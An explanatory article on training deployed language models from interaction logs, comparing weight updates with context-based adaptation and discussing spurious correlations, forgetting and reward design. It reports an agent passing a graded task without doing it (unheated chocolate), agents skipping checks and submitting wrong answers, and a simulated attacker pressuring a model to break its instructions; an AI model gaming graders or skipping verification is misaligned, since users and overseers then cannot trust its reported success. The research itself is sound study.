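# Updating language model weights from deployment interaction logs, and the risk of learning spurious correlations

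## What does it mean to update a deployed language model from its interaction logs?

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Each use of a deployed model, in a chat assistant or a code editor, can leave an interaction log, which is a record of what the user asked, what the model answered and what the user did afterwards. Developers can train the model on these logs, so that reactions to earlier answers affect later ones. The logs are valuable because they record real users doing real work, which is hard to simulate. But users' reactions are an unreliable measure of quality, since a person can thank an assistant for a wrong answer or abandon a right one. A model trained on such reactions can learn habits that don't improve its answers.

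### Weights, context and a single correction

Suppose a user in Lisbon asks an assistant to draft an invitation to a meeting on 3 April. The assistant writes the date as 04/03. The user replies that in Portugal the day goes first, and the assistant sends a new draft with 03/04.

Software first splits the user's request into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. The model then produces its answer one token at a time, computing a probability for every possible next token before each one. It computes these probabilities using numbers called weights, or parameters. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* describes a model as large sets of such numbers and code that uses them; training repeatedly makes small adjustments to the numbers and does not store copies of the training sentences. The context is all the text given to the model when it answers: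 the developer's instructions, the conversation so far, and any notes that other software has fetched.

The second draft had the right date because the correction was in the context. The weights had not changed, so the assistant may well write 04/03 again if the user opens a new conversation next week. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) observes more generally that a model can work out from a user's reply how to improve, but loses the improvement once the reply is no longer in the context. Some products copy notes about a user into later conversations, which helps but still works through the context. Researchers use "continual learning" for both changing the weights and adding to the context, which causes some confusion. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark for agents that learn from experience, therefore gives two definitions, one for neural networks whose parameters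 change and one for agents that keep memories and skills outside the model.

To make the lesson last without a note, a developer has to change the weights, usually by gradient steps. In each step, the training procedure calculates whether raising or lowering each trainable weight would make a wanted output more probable, or an unwanted one less probable, and then changes all of these weights slightly in those directions. A step on the Lisbon conversation would make 03/04 more probable after a similar request. The model uses the same weights for everyone else's requests, so the step might also change how it writes dates in an invitation for somebody in Chicago.

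Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, takes less computing than changing every weight. It leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on called an adapter. For each weight matrix it covers, the adapter has two thin matrices whose product is added to the original. The rank is the shorter dimension of these thin matrices. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, 2026) uses rank 32 for a nine-billion-parameter model. At that rank, a square matrix with 4,096 rows needs about 262,000 trainable numbers instead of 16.8 million. An operator could keep one adapter for the user in Lisbon and another for the user in Chicago, both on top of the same model.

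Two more terms come from reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and gets scores for them. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, defines both for Tab, a model in the code editor Cursor that suggests a programmer's next edit. The policy is the model being trained, seen as a rule for choosing actions. The reward is a number attached to each action, and training makes high-reward actions more likely. In the Lisbon case, a developer might give the first draft a reward of −1 because the user objected to it. The user never gave a number, so the developer had to decide that this kind of objection means −1, and much of the trouble with interaction logs starts with that decision.

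### From a frozen release to a loop

Developers usually prepare data, train a language model on a very large body of text (pre-training), train it further to follow instructions and behave well (post-training), test it, and release it with fixed weights. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual model as "trained once, frozen and deployed". Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tells developers that models with the same snapshot date are identical on every platform and do not change.

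Freezing a deployed model's weights keeps its evaluations applicable. Between release and retirement, a model accumulates a benchmark report, integration tests and a red-team review, in which testers try to make it misbehave. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) points out that each of these refers to one specific set of weights, so once the weights change, they describe a model that is no longer running. On this view, "loss of certification" is a bigger drawback of learning in deployment than computing time.

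Learning from interaction logs turns the one-way process into a loop. The operator serves a model and logs its interactions with users. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* writes each logged interaction as a triple $(x, y, u)$, where $x$ is the user's task with whatever came before it, $y$ is the logged response and $u$ is the user's next turn. In the Lisbon conversation, $u$ is the remark about Portuguese dates. In many other conversations, $u$ is simply the next request and gives no reliable basis for changing anything. The operator then extracts a learning signal from the log, which training uses to make some responses more likely and others less likely. After updating the weights, the operator tests that nothing important has got worse and releases the new version to users, whose reactions are recorded in the next log.

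Cursor runs this loop commercially for Composer, its coding agent. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes software in the editor that turns user actions into signals, a pipeline that carries those signals to the training system, and evaluations that each new checkpoint (a saved version of the weights) must pass before deployment.

*CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026) describes a smaller research version of such a system. It serves an eight-billion-parameter model through an ordinary chat interface, with one graphics processor answering requests while another trains. Each finished interaction is stored with its reward. Once the store holds enough examples, the trainer draws a random batch, updates a LoRA adapter, and loads the result into the running server. The published algorithm has no step at which a test could reject a bad update.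 The experiment also had no human users. Another model played an attacker who tried to talk the system out of its instructions, and an automatic checker supplied the rewards. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the machinery works, but weak evidence about what a model would learn from people's reactions.

### How often the weights change, and for whom

Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain contrast their own practice with that of most providers, who release a new model every few months. In test-time training, at the other extreme, a model updates some of its weights while processing an input. *Self-Generated Feedback Destabilizes Test-Time Training* (Luo, Li and Ghanem, 2026) studies models that take one gradient step after every 1,024 tokens.

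| Setting | When the weights change | What changes | Where the signal comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional release | Every few months | A new version of the whole model | Mostly fixed datasets and paid labellers |
| Composer | About every five hours | All the weights | Real users' reactions |
| Tab | Every 1.5 to 2 hours | The Tab model | Suggestions that users accept or reject |
| CLaaS | Whenever the store holds enough examples | A LoRA adapter | An automatic checker |
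| Mirtaheri and colleagues | After each round of 16 attempts at a task | A LoRA adapter | Benchmark graders and other feedback from the environment |
| Luo and colleagues | After every 1,024 tokens | Part of the last few layers | The text itself, through next-token prediction |

The experiment in the last row differs from the others in its training signal as well as its speed. The model learns to predict the text it has just processed, without feedback from anyone. The experiment belongs in the table because the model's weights also change during use and some of that text is the model's own output.

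Cursor has a technical reason to update its model quickly. The standard formula for improving a policy from rewards assumes that the data is on-policy, meaning that the version being trained produced the actions in it. After each update, the existing logs come from an older version, and Cursor can get new on-policy data only by deploying the updated model. But fast updates leave less time for testing. Automated tests can run within a five-hour cycle, but an outside review that takes weeks cannot finish before the checkpoint is replaced.

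However often the weights change, an update can reach every user or only some of them. Composer is one shared model, so a lesson from some users' reactions reaches all of them, although Cursor is exploring versions for single organisations. Mirtaheri and colleagues use an adapter that specialises in one code repository or one database, and the base model stays the same for everyone else. In the Lisbon example, an adapter for that user could correctly learn to put the day first in dates. A shared model would need to learn a conditional rule, such as "day first for readers in Portugal", but the log contains only the complaint. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* treats the problem as deciding both what to learn and who should receive the update.

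### What the large companies do with chats

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all reserve the right to train on some consumer conversations, under different settings.

OpenAI may train on what individuals type into ChatGPT and its coding agent, Codex, unless they opt out, according to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*. Sharing is on by default for Free, Plus and Pro accounts. Users can turn off the "Improve the model for everyone" setting, as OpenAI's *What if I want to keep my history on* explains, and this applies to new conversations. OpenAI does not train on Temporary Chats. If a user gives a thumbs up or thumbs down, OpenAI may train on the entire conversation around it, even if the user has opted out. OpenAI does not train on data from its business products or API by default.

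Anthropic trains on consumer chats and coding sessions when the account's setting allows it. Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) introduced this arrangement, asking new users to choose at sign-up and existing users to choose by 8 October 2025. Anthropic presented the change as giving users a choice, while Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, interpreted it as a move from opt-in to opt-out because the new policy permits training unless the user disables the setting. Anthropic keeps the data for up to five years if the user allows training and for 30 days if not. According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, the company excludes Incognito chats but may train on conversations that users rate thumbs up or down, and may use conversations flagged for safety review to train models for its safeguards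 team. Commercial customers have different terms.

Google's relevant setting is "Keep activity". Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, updated in October 2026, describes human reviewers who read a subset of chats and judge whether the responses were inaccurate, harmful or of low quality. The reviewers also write better responses, which Google uses to improve its models. Google keeps reviewed chats for up to three years. It does not train on temporary chats. If a user turns "Keep activity" off, Google does not use their future chats to improve its models unless they send feedback, in which case it also collects up to the last 24 hours of their chats. The settings do not stop Google from turning chats into anonymised data for improving its services.

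Permission to train on conversations does not amount to continuous updating. It leaves open when the training happens, by what method, and whether the user's reaction counts as a reward or the text merely joins a larger dataset. Anthropic's policy gives the clearest hint about timing. According to Anthropic's *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?*, switching training off removes a user's stored chats from future training runs, but the data stays in runs that have already started and in models already trained. This describes separate runs, each ending in a fixed model. OpenAI says that ChatGPT improves through further training on people's conversations but gives no schedule. The Lisbon correction might help shape a later release of one of these assistants, but the policies give no reason to think it changes the model that the same user talks to the next morning.

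### Spurious correlations

A café owner reads her comment cards and finds that the happiest ones come from days when she served lemon cake. She starts baking it every day, but the cards do not improve. She had previously made lemon cake only on Saturdays, when her customers were not in a hurry, so the cake was correlated with praise in the cards without causing it.

In training from interaction logs, a spurious correlation is a link between a feature of responses and the learning signal that exists for some reason other than the feature making responses better. Suppose people tend to say thank you after easy questions, and easy questions tend to get short answers. If training rewards thanks, it can make answers shorter, including answers to hard questions that need the length. A gradient step does not distinguish a feature that caused the thanks from one that was merely present in the same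 response.

More data removes only some spurious correlations. When an adapter is trained on a few dozen conversations with one user, an irrelevant feature can correlate with good reactions by chance, and a larger log will eliminate many of these correlations. But if most users tend to thank the model for short answers, the correlation between short answers and thanks would remain however many users were added. A large shared log would then only give the training procedure more evidence for it.

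### Sessions, streams and releases

How long a wrong lesson lasts depends on where the system stored it. Research on the subject uses three time scales that are easy to confuse: the session, the stream and the series of releases. A session is one continuous interaction, such as a conversation or one attempt at a programming task. A stream is a longer sequence of tasks or texts over which adaptation persists. Mirtaheri and colleagues use streams of 21 to 44 related tasks. Their agent gets a fresh session of the environment for each attempt, but what it has learned carries over from one task to the next. Fallah and colleagues use a stream of 100 scenarios. Luo and colleagues use a stream of about 128,000 tokens, which is short enough to fit inside one long session, but the model generates 105 chunks of text in it and can update its weights after each one. A series of releases runs over months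 or years, with new training data and a round of testing between one model and the next.

Suppose the assistant wrongly concludes from the Lisbon exchange that everybody wants dates written with the day first. If the conclusion exists only in the context, it disappears when the session ends. If it is stored in an adapter that persists over a stream, it comes back in every new session. If it gets into a shared release, it also affects users in Chicago. Some of them will complain and others will fix the date by hand without mentioning it, and both kinds of conversation can end up in the logs for the next release.

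## How does changing the weights differ from changing the prompt?

A developer could make the Lisbon correction last by adding a note to the context of every new conversation or by training an adapter. Adding the note is a form of prompt-side adaptation, which leaves the weights unchanged. Either method would correct the next invitation, but they differ in the resources they require, how widely the correction affects the model's behavior, and how easily someone can find and remove it.

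| | Changing the context | Changing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| What the system stores | Text, such as notes, rules or past attempts | Numbers, in the model itself or in an adapter |
| Capacity | The context window sets a limit; a larger store outside it needs a search step | Takes up no context, but all lessons share the same numbers and can interfere |
| Cost | More text to process at every use | Training computation up front, then no extra text |
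| Speed | Works on the next request | Works after training and loading |
| Persistence | As long as software keeps supplying the text | Until later training overwrites it or the operator restores older weights |
| Who it affects | Anyone whose context includes the text | Everyone served by those weights or that adapter |
| Can a person read it? | Yes | No; people have to infer it from the model's behaviour |
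| How to undo it | Delete or edit the note | Remove the adapter or go back to an older version, losing the other lessons too |

The context window is the most text that a model can take in at once, and past attempts at real tasks fill it quickly. Mirtaheri and colleagues allowed 75,776 tokens for retained experience. By the last task in their programming environment, this was enough for attempts at only about six of the 21 earlier tasks. *Decoupling Memory from Context* (Farhat and Desmond, 2026) proposes keeping strategies in a graph outside the context and fetching only the part relevant to each request. The graph can then grow without lengthening the context, but the method depends on the search finding the right strategy.

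Weight updates avoid this limit but need hardware for training. The CLaaS system of Fallah and colleagues, for example, used a second graphics processor. A training step took 5 to 10 seconds and a conversation took 30 to 60 seconds, and training did not delay the conversations.

### Learning with frozen weights

Readable lessons can be useful even when feedback is sparse. In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) tested an agent that served simulated bank customers and could search about 700 policy documents. Its weights stayed fixed, but after each conversation it wrote a rule of the form "when this situation arises, do this", which it could search for in later conversations.

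Without the rules, Mistral Large succeeded in 6.4% of attempts. This rose to 10.3% when the agent was told after each conversation whether it had succeeded, and to 17.0% when it also received the correct sequence of actions after a failure. Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 24.8% to 39.7% with the same kind of corrections. An agent told only that it had failed could write down what to avoid, but the system did not let it state a correct action, because it had no evidence for one.

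The rules also worked for a model that had not written them. Mistral Large reached 28.9% with the rules from Claude Sonnet 5's run, better than with its own. An adapter cannot move between two such models because its matrices fit only the model it was trained on.

The setup favoured learning, because the agent met the same 97 tasks four times each and the feedback was always correct. Each condition ran only once, and all three authors work for the company that makes the memory system. The experiment shows that an agent can improve on recurring problems without training, but it provides little evidence about new kinds of problem or unreliable feedback.

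### The same tasks with both methods

Mirtaheri and colleagues made the most direct comparison between changing the weights and changing the prompt. They gave the model Qwen3.5-9B a total of 109 tasks in four environments, with each environment's tasks presented in five random orders. The tasks were fixing issues in the Python library xarray, working with files through the APIs of simulated apps, measuring temperatures in a simulated laboratory, and repairing faulty queries to a financial database.

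The agent made 16 attempts at each new task, and only these counted towards its score. It then adapted, tried the same task again for more experience, and moved on. The score therefore measured how well lessons from earlier tasks helped with a task the agent had not yet learned from.

To adapt the model through its prompt, the researchers put complete past attempts, including the feedback, into the context. They tried four policies for choosing which attempts to keep. The best policy kept one successful attempt per task and stopped adding attempts when the context was full. To update the weights, they used either GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, or self-distillation, which trains the model to match the output it would produce if given extra information, such as a successful attempt.

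| Success rate (%) | xarray | Apps | Laboratory | Database | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 13.4 | 57.7 | 15.6 | 28.5 | 28.8 |
| Self-distillation | 16.8 | 44.8 | 19.2 | 27.8 | 27.1 |
| GRPO | 21.8 | 61.3 | 31.8 | 33.1 | 37.0 |
| Best context policy | 33.4 | 78.2 | 53.2 | 32.7 | 49.4 |
| Same context policy with GRPO | 37.6 | 74.5 | 58.1 | 36.3 | 51.6 |

Putting past attempts in the context raised the mean by 20.6 percentage points, compared with 8.2 for GRPO alone. Adding GRPO to the best context policy gained only another 2.2 points, and the combination did worse than context alone in the app environment. GRPO helped more when added to a weaker context policy that also kept failed attempts, raising the mean from 43.5% to 49.8% and improving results in all 20 pairings of environment and task order.

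The database environment had about twice as many tasks as any other, and it was the only one where GRPO alone slightly beat the best context policy. Weight updates might therefore catch up with context policies over longer streams, but one environment is weak evidence. Self-distillation's poor result is also hard to interpret because the experiment compared two complete recipes at different budgets. Self-distillation received 48 attempts per task and took three gradient steps, while GRPO received 32 and took eight.

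### How GRPO works

GRPO stands for group relative policy optimisation. It compares several attempts at the same task and makes the better ones more likely. In the version used by Mirtaheri and colleagues, the model first makes 16 attempts with the same weights and the same context. A grader gives each attempt $i$ a reward $r_i$ between 0 and 1. The attempt's advantage is its reward minus the group's average:

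$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{16}\sum_{j=1}^{16} r_j$$

If four of 16 attempts pass with a reward of 1 and twelve fail with a reward of 0, the average reward is 0.25, so each pass has an advantage of 0.75 and each failure has an advantage of −0.25. If all 16 pass or all 16 fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

The procedure then applies an attempt's advantage to every token that the model wrote in it. For each token it calculates $\rho$, the token's probability under the current weights divided by its probability when the model made the attempt. Gradient steps increase the average over all tokens of

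$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,0.8,\,1.28)\,A\big)$$

where "clip" replaces any ratio below 0.8 with 0.8 and any ratio above 1.28 with 1.28. A token in a successful attempt earns no further credit once it has become 28% more probable. A token in a failed attempt stops counting once it has become 20% less probable. This keeps one group of attempts from changing the model too much. After four gradient steps, the model makes new attempts with the updated weights.

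Other versions also divide the advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. That standard deviation is about 0.43 in the example above, so the advantages become 1.73 and −0.58. Many versions add a penalty for moving away from the original model, but Mirtaheri and colleagues left this penalty out.

GRPO is hard to use with interaction logs because a user normally asks once and reacts to one answer, so there is no group of 16 reactions to average. Fallah and colleagues ruled out GRPO for this reason and chose methods that can learn from a single attempt.

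### A shortcut learned from the context

Keeping past attempts in the context saved the agent a lot of work. It read less of the xarray code, and in the app environment it almost stopped looking up documentation, because the retained attempts already showed which functions to call. But it also skipped checks that it needed for the current task. In the database environment, it increasingly submitted a repair without running any queries first. Adaptation through context produced more successes there but also more wrong submissions.

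In one app task, the agent had to split a $119 electricity bill equally among four people, so each roommate owed $29.75. In one attempt with past experience in its context, the agent requested $31.25 from each roommate and submitted immediately. In an attempt with both context and GRPO training, it calculated the right amount and read back the payment requests before submitting. The agent succeeded in 10 of 16 attempts with context alone and in all 16 with both.

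The same pattern appeared in the other environments. With GRPO added, the agent still made few unnecessary lookups, but it more often reran a test after editing code or inspected a substance during an experiment. In the database environment, the share of attempts that included a query fell, then rose back towards its original level. Mirtaheri and colleagues suggest that GRPO corrects habits that the context encourages but the current task does not reward. This is plausible because the 16 attempts share a context and differ mainly in what the agent does with it. If attempts that include a check succeed more often, GRPO makes checking more likely. But the researchers did not force or forbid checks, so they cannot tell how much of the improvement came from checking.

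Combining the two methods makes the adaptation harder to undo. The researchers removed either the retained attempts or the adapter from some of the final agents that had learned through both. One agent solved 43.8% of the xarray tasks with both, 32.1% with only the adapter and 23.6% with only the retained attempts. The agent had already seen these tasks, so the figures may include memorisation. Even so, deleting the retained attempts, which are readable, would have left some of what it had learned in the weights.

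### Why CLaaS favoured weight updates

Fallah and colleagues found the opposite ranking in an experiment with a simulated attacker. After 100 scenarios, the unadapted model followed all the rules in its instructions in 27.2% of cases, the model with past feedback in its context in 24.1%, and the model trained by self-distillation in 75.2%. These figures include scenarios that the model had already trained on. On scenarios not yet encountered, self-distillation averaged 61.2% and feedback in context averaged 28.3%, so memorisation alone does not explain the difference.

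Differences in what the context contained may explain part of the disagreement. Mirtaheri and colleagues showed the agent complete attempts, and under their best policy it saw only successful ones. Fallah and colleagues filled a 20,000-token context with the attacker's messages, the verdicts and written feedback, but left out the model's own earlier responses. Their model therefore saw many attacks but no examples of good answers to them.

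The lessons were different too. An agent that keeps working on xarray can reuse facts about where things are in the code. In CLaaS, every scenario brought a new combination of rules, so the details of an old attack were of limited help. The model needed a general habit of following its instructions under pressure, which may be easier to train into the weights than to convey through examples.

CLaaS also keeps finished conversations in a replay buffer, so the trainer can use each one in several updates. With self-distillation, the final success rate was 45.3% when conversations stayed in the buffer for at most one update and 75.2% when they stayed for up to 50. Reuse has a limit because the conversations become increasingly off-policy as the weights change. With REINFORCE++, another reinforcement learning method, the success rate improved from 31.2% to 43.9% as the age limit rose from 1 to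 25 updates, but collapsed at 50. Even with an age limit of one update, both methods beat the model that learned through context, so replay cannot fully explain their advantage.

Neither team tried the other's context method on its own tasks, which would test these explanations. Other studies support the idea that whether it is better to change the weights or the context depends on the task. *WHALE* (Kim, Lee et al., 2026) compared training a model's weights to improving its harness, the code that manages its context and tools. For answering questions with a search tool, improving the harness alone matched the best training result with far fewer attempts. For mathematics, improving the harness barely helped until a small weight update had improved the model.

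*Learning, Fast and Slow* (Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues, 2026) alternates between changing the prompts and changing the weights. A language model criticises attempts and rewrites the prompts, a method called GEPA. Reinforcement learning then updates the weights for a few steps using those prompts, and the cycle repeats. On a difficult fact-checking task, the new weights alone gave 11.6% accuracy, the new prompt alone 10.6%, and the two together 21.2%. On mathematics, almost all of the gain came from the weights. The new weights and prompt had also become dependent on each other. When the researchers gave the trained fact-checking model a prompt optimised for the original model, its accuracy fell to 17.9%. An operator who edits the prompt after a weight update could similarly lose some of the update's benefit.

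### Forgetting

A weight update can damage abilities unrelated to what it was meant to teach. Changing the prompt leaves the weights intact, but Harrington, Saxena and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*, found that it can also cause severe forgetting. They adapted the model Qwen3-8B to using tools, then to answering questions about finance, and then to biology. GEPA, a method that rewrites the prompt, improved the finance score by almost 40 percentage points, but nearly all of this gain disappeared when it rewrote the prompt for biology.

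The model probably had not lost any knowledge of finance. Each subject required a different answer format, and the graders gave no credit for the wrong one, so instructions suited to biology could have put correct financial answers in the wrong format. The operator could have saved the finance prompt and used it again. A single prompt that software keeps rewriting stores lessons for different tasks poorly, but its failures are easier to reverse than those caused by changing the weights.

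SDFT, which pulled the model towards its own previous version while it learned each new subject, was the only method to finish at or above the original score on all three. Harrington and colleagues also report results for SDPO, which they describe as a sequential form of DPO, a method that trains on pairs of better and worse responses. Mirtaheri and colleagues use the same abbreviation for self-distillation, so the two sets of results should not be pooled.

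Several studies measure how far training has moved a model by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the trained policy and the original one:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{train}}\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}})=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{train}}}\left[\log\frac{\pi_{\text{train}}(y)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y)}\right]$$

This divergence is zero if the two policies give every response the same probability, and it grows as the trained model favours responses that the original would rarely produce. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) found that the divergence on the new task determines how much a model forgets. Models trained with reinforcement learning forgot less than models trained with supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model to imitate given answers, even when both learned the new task equally well. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) attributes this advantage mainly to on-policy data. It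 also found that approximately on-policy data can reduce forgetting efficiently, which is encouraging for an operator whose logs come from a model only a few updates old.

Putting part of what the model learns into the prompt can further reduce how far training moves it from the original model. At the same level of reward, the alternating method of Tiwari and colleagues produced up to 70% less KL divergence than reinforcement learning alone. It also preserved the model's ability to learn new tasks. After ordinary reinforcement learning on mathematics, further training on fact-checking left the model near 0% accuracy, whereas after the alternating method the same further training worked about as well as it did on the original model.

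Facts that change pose a different problem, because the model should replace some of what it knows and keep the rest. Harrington and colleagues trained models on monthly changes to Wikipedia and also tested them on facts that had stayed the same. Models trained with GRPO learned some of the changes without a comparable loss on the unchanged facts. With SDFT, the score on unchanged facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15 out of a possible 1.

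However, most of this damage disappeared in a cleaner version of the test. The researchers removed edits that only affected formatting, had a language model filter out other trivial changes, and gave partial credit for nearly correct answers. SDFT then preserved the unchanged facts but did not learn the new ones. Much of the apparent forgetting may have come from training on edits that contained no new fact, but the scoring also changed, so the size of that effect is unclear.

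### Graders and noisy rewards

Most of these studies used tasks with a grader, and none trained on the ambiguous reactions of real users. Software tests and other automatic checks are usually much better evidence of success than a user's reaction.

Even so, they sometimes reward the wrong thing. One laboratory task asked the agent to melt some chocolate, measure its temperature and choose a box according to whether the result was above −10°C. The unadapted model once waited without heating the chocolate, measured 10°C, chose the right box and passed. A method that learns from rewards would have made the model more likely to repeat that attempt. In a database task, the grader instead rejected correct answers because their rows were in a different order, although the instructions had not specified an order.

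A stock market task in the study by Harrington and colleagues comes closest, among these comparisons, to learning from ambiguous user reactions. The model read a company's annual report and predicted whether its share price would rise or fall over the next 30 days. The price movement was recorded correctly, but it depended on many things besides the report, so a careful reading could earn no reward and a careless one could earn full reward. A user's reaction can also depend on things other than the quality of the model's response.

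GRPO had handled changing facts best, but it was among the methods that got worse when its rewards were mostly noise. As it trained on reports from 2015 to 2020, its accuracy fell on both earlier and later years. SDFT's accuracy stayed at about 50% on past years and rose to about 62% on future ones, though the rise could be partly due to chance because there were only 50 test reports per year.

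## How is a logged conversation turned into a weight update?

The log of the Lisbon conversation contains no score or finished training example, so a developer has to construct one. The four common methods each assume something different about users.

| Method | What it does with the Lisbon log | What it assumes about users |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Makes the 04/03 draft more probable | The answers they received are worth copying |
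| Reward model | Trains a second model to predict complaints like this one, then trains the assistant to get good predictions | Their reactions, and their silences, track the quality of answers |
| Policy gradient on live outcomes | Counts the complaint as a low reward and makes the whole draft less probable | One observable action measures success |
| Self-distillation | Rereads the draft in the light of the complaint and makes the wrong characters less probable | Their next message, if it is relevant, shows how the answer should have differed |

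### Supervised fine-tuning on logged answers

Supervised fine-tuning treats every logged answer as one to imitate. For a request $x$ and an answer with tokens $y_1,\dots,y_T$, gradient steps increase

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log \pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the policy with weights $\theta$, and $y_{<t}$ is the part of the answer before token $t$. Every token in the answer becomes more probable, and the user's reply has no effect.

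Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, tried this on Qwen3-4B, using answers that GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 had given to real people. The model's score on AlpacaEval 2.0, which measures how often a judge model prefers its answers to GPT-4 Turbo's after adjusting for length, fell from 37.9 to 18.9. Its score on IFEval, a test of following explicit instructions, fell from 81.9 to 73.2. The scores probably fell because some of the answers came from an older model that does worse than Qwen3-4B on many of these tests, and because users had expressed some dissatisfaction in more than half of the conversations.

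A developer can instead improve the answers before training on them. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) looked for follow-up messages in which a user tried again and gave feedback. They had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct rewrite the earlier answer using that feedback, and discarded any rewrite that a reward model scored below the original. They then trained with DPO, which makes the rewrite more probable relative to the original. This worked better than only imitating the rewrites, and they found that filtering for quality was essential.

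Training on rewritten answers doesn't always help. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* used rewritten answers from 15,000 real interactions to train Qwen3-8B. The model's AlpacaEval score fell slightly, from 44.5 to 43.4 with imitation and to 43.8 with DPO. One risk is that a model rewriting an answer to correct a fact will also change the answer's style or structure. The model is then trained on those incidental changes as if the user had wanted them.

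### Reinforcement learning against a reward model

Other methods use the reaction as a label. The developer trains a reward model to predict, from a request and an answer, whether the user will react well, for example by copying the text. The assistant then writes new answers to logged requests, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes the high-scoring ones more probable. Because the reward model can score any number of answers to one request, the developer can use GRPO, which needs a group of answers to the same request. But the training then relies on predicted reactions to answers that no user has seen.

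A reaction such as copying also depends on whether the user had any reason to act. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) separates the two. Let $Y^*$ be 1 if the user likes the answer and $T$ be 1 if the user is disposed to give feedback. The log records a copy only when both are 1:

$$Y = Y^*\times T$$

Suppose that 80% of coding answers and 80% of advice answers satisfy their users. Only satisfied users copy answers, programmers 75% of the time and advice-seekers 5%. Users will then copy 60% of coding answers and 4% of advice answers. A reward model trained directly on copying would score coding answers far higher, although users were equally satisfied with both kinds. Reinforcement learning could then push the assistant to put something copyable in its advice. Correcting for this requires an estimate of how likely each user was to react, which the log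 doesn't contain.

Many requests get no reaction. For these, Jin and colleagues summarised each user's past conversations as a short description of their preferences. They used an existing reward model, given this description, to score 64 candidate answers, then paired the best and worst for DPO. This assumes that a user's earlier preferences also apply to the present request.

### Policy gradient on live outcomes

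Cursor's Tab model learns directly from what users do, without a reward model in between. For each request, it either suggests an edit or shows nothing, and the user accepts or rejects the suggestion. Jackson and colleagues illustrate the training with a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, the average reward for showing a suggestion is

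$$0.75p-0.25(1-p)=p-0.25$$

Showing the suggestion therefore has a positive expected reward only when the chance of acceptance exceeds 25%. If 100 programmers see a suggestion and 10 accept it, the total reward is 7.5 − 22.5 = −15, so it would have been better to show nothing. If 40 accept it, the total is 30 − 15 = +15. The developer can choose another threshold $t$ by setting the reward to $1-t$ for an accepted suggestion and $-t$ for a rejected one. Cursor's actual reward also depends on the suggestion's size and on possible jumps to other places in the code.

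To turn these rewards into a weight update, Cursor uses the policy gradient theorem:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_\theta}\big[R(s,a)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\big]$$

Here $s$ is the state of the user's code, $a$ is the model's action, $R$ is the reward and $J$ is the average reward. The term $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$ is the direction in which to change the weights to make that action more probable. The trainer multiplies this direction by the reward, so a positive reward makes the action more probable and a negative one makes it less probable. Averaging these products over many logged actions estimates how to change the weights to increase the average reward. This method doesn't require anyone to work out why a user rejected a suggestion, or the model to output a probability of acceptance. But the model has to vary its actions, because it can't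 learn about a suggestion that it never shows.

An alternative is to leave the model unchanged and filter its output. According to Jackson and colleagues, GitHub Copilot did this in 2022 with a small separate model that used 11 features, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion. If its score was below 15%, Copilot showed no suggestion. Cursor chose to train Tab itself, so that the decision to show a suggestion could use what the model had learned about code.

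The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If the number of requests was the same, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and had fewer to dismiss. Neither figure shows whether the accepted code was correct. Still, code completion suits this method unusually well because users respond immediately to one specific suggestion, whereas a chat user's next message is often about something else.

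### Self-distillation from the next message

A reward gives the same verdict on every token in an answer, but a written complaint often makes clear which part was wrong. Kleine Buening and colleagues use a language model's ability to understand such complaints. They give the model the original request again, together with the user's next message and an instruction to use that message as guidance. The model doesn't write a new answer. It only recalculates the probability of each token in the old one. The token's advantage is the change in its log-probability:

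$$A_i=\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x,u,y_{<i})-\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x,y_{<i})$$

where $x$ is the conversation up to and including the request, $u$ is the next message and $y_i$ is the $i$-th token of the answer. The trainer uses these advantages in the policy gradient in place of the reward. Tokens that look better in hindsight become more probable, and tokens that look worse become less probable.

In their example, a user asks whether water is wet and requests a YES or NO answer. The assistant answers "YES, water is wet." and the user complains, "I said YES or NO only." Suppose the model originally gave "YES" a probability of 0.80, and gives it 0.84 after seeing the complaint. The advantage of "YES" is log 0.84 − log 0.80, or about +0.05, so training barely changes its probability. Suppose the comma's probability falls from 0.60 to 0.03 after the complaint, because the answer should have stopped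 at "YES". The comma's advantage is about −3.0, so training makes it much less probable. The words after the comma may get smaller penalties, because once the answer has continued past "YES", "water" is a natural next word even for a model that has seen the complaint.

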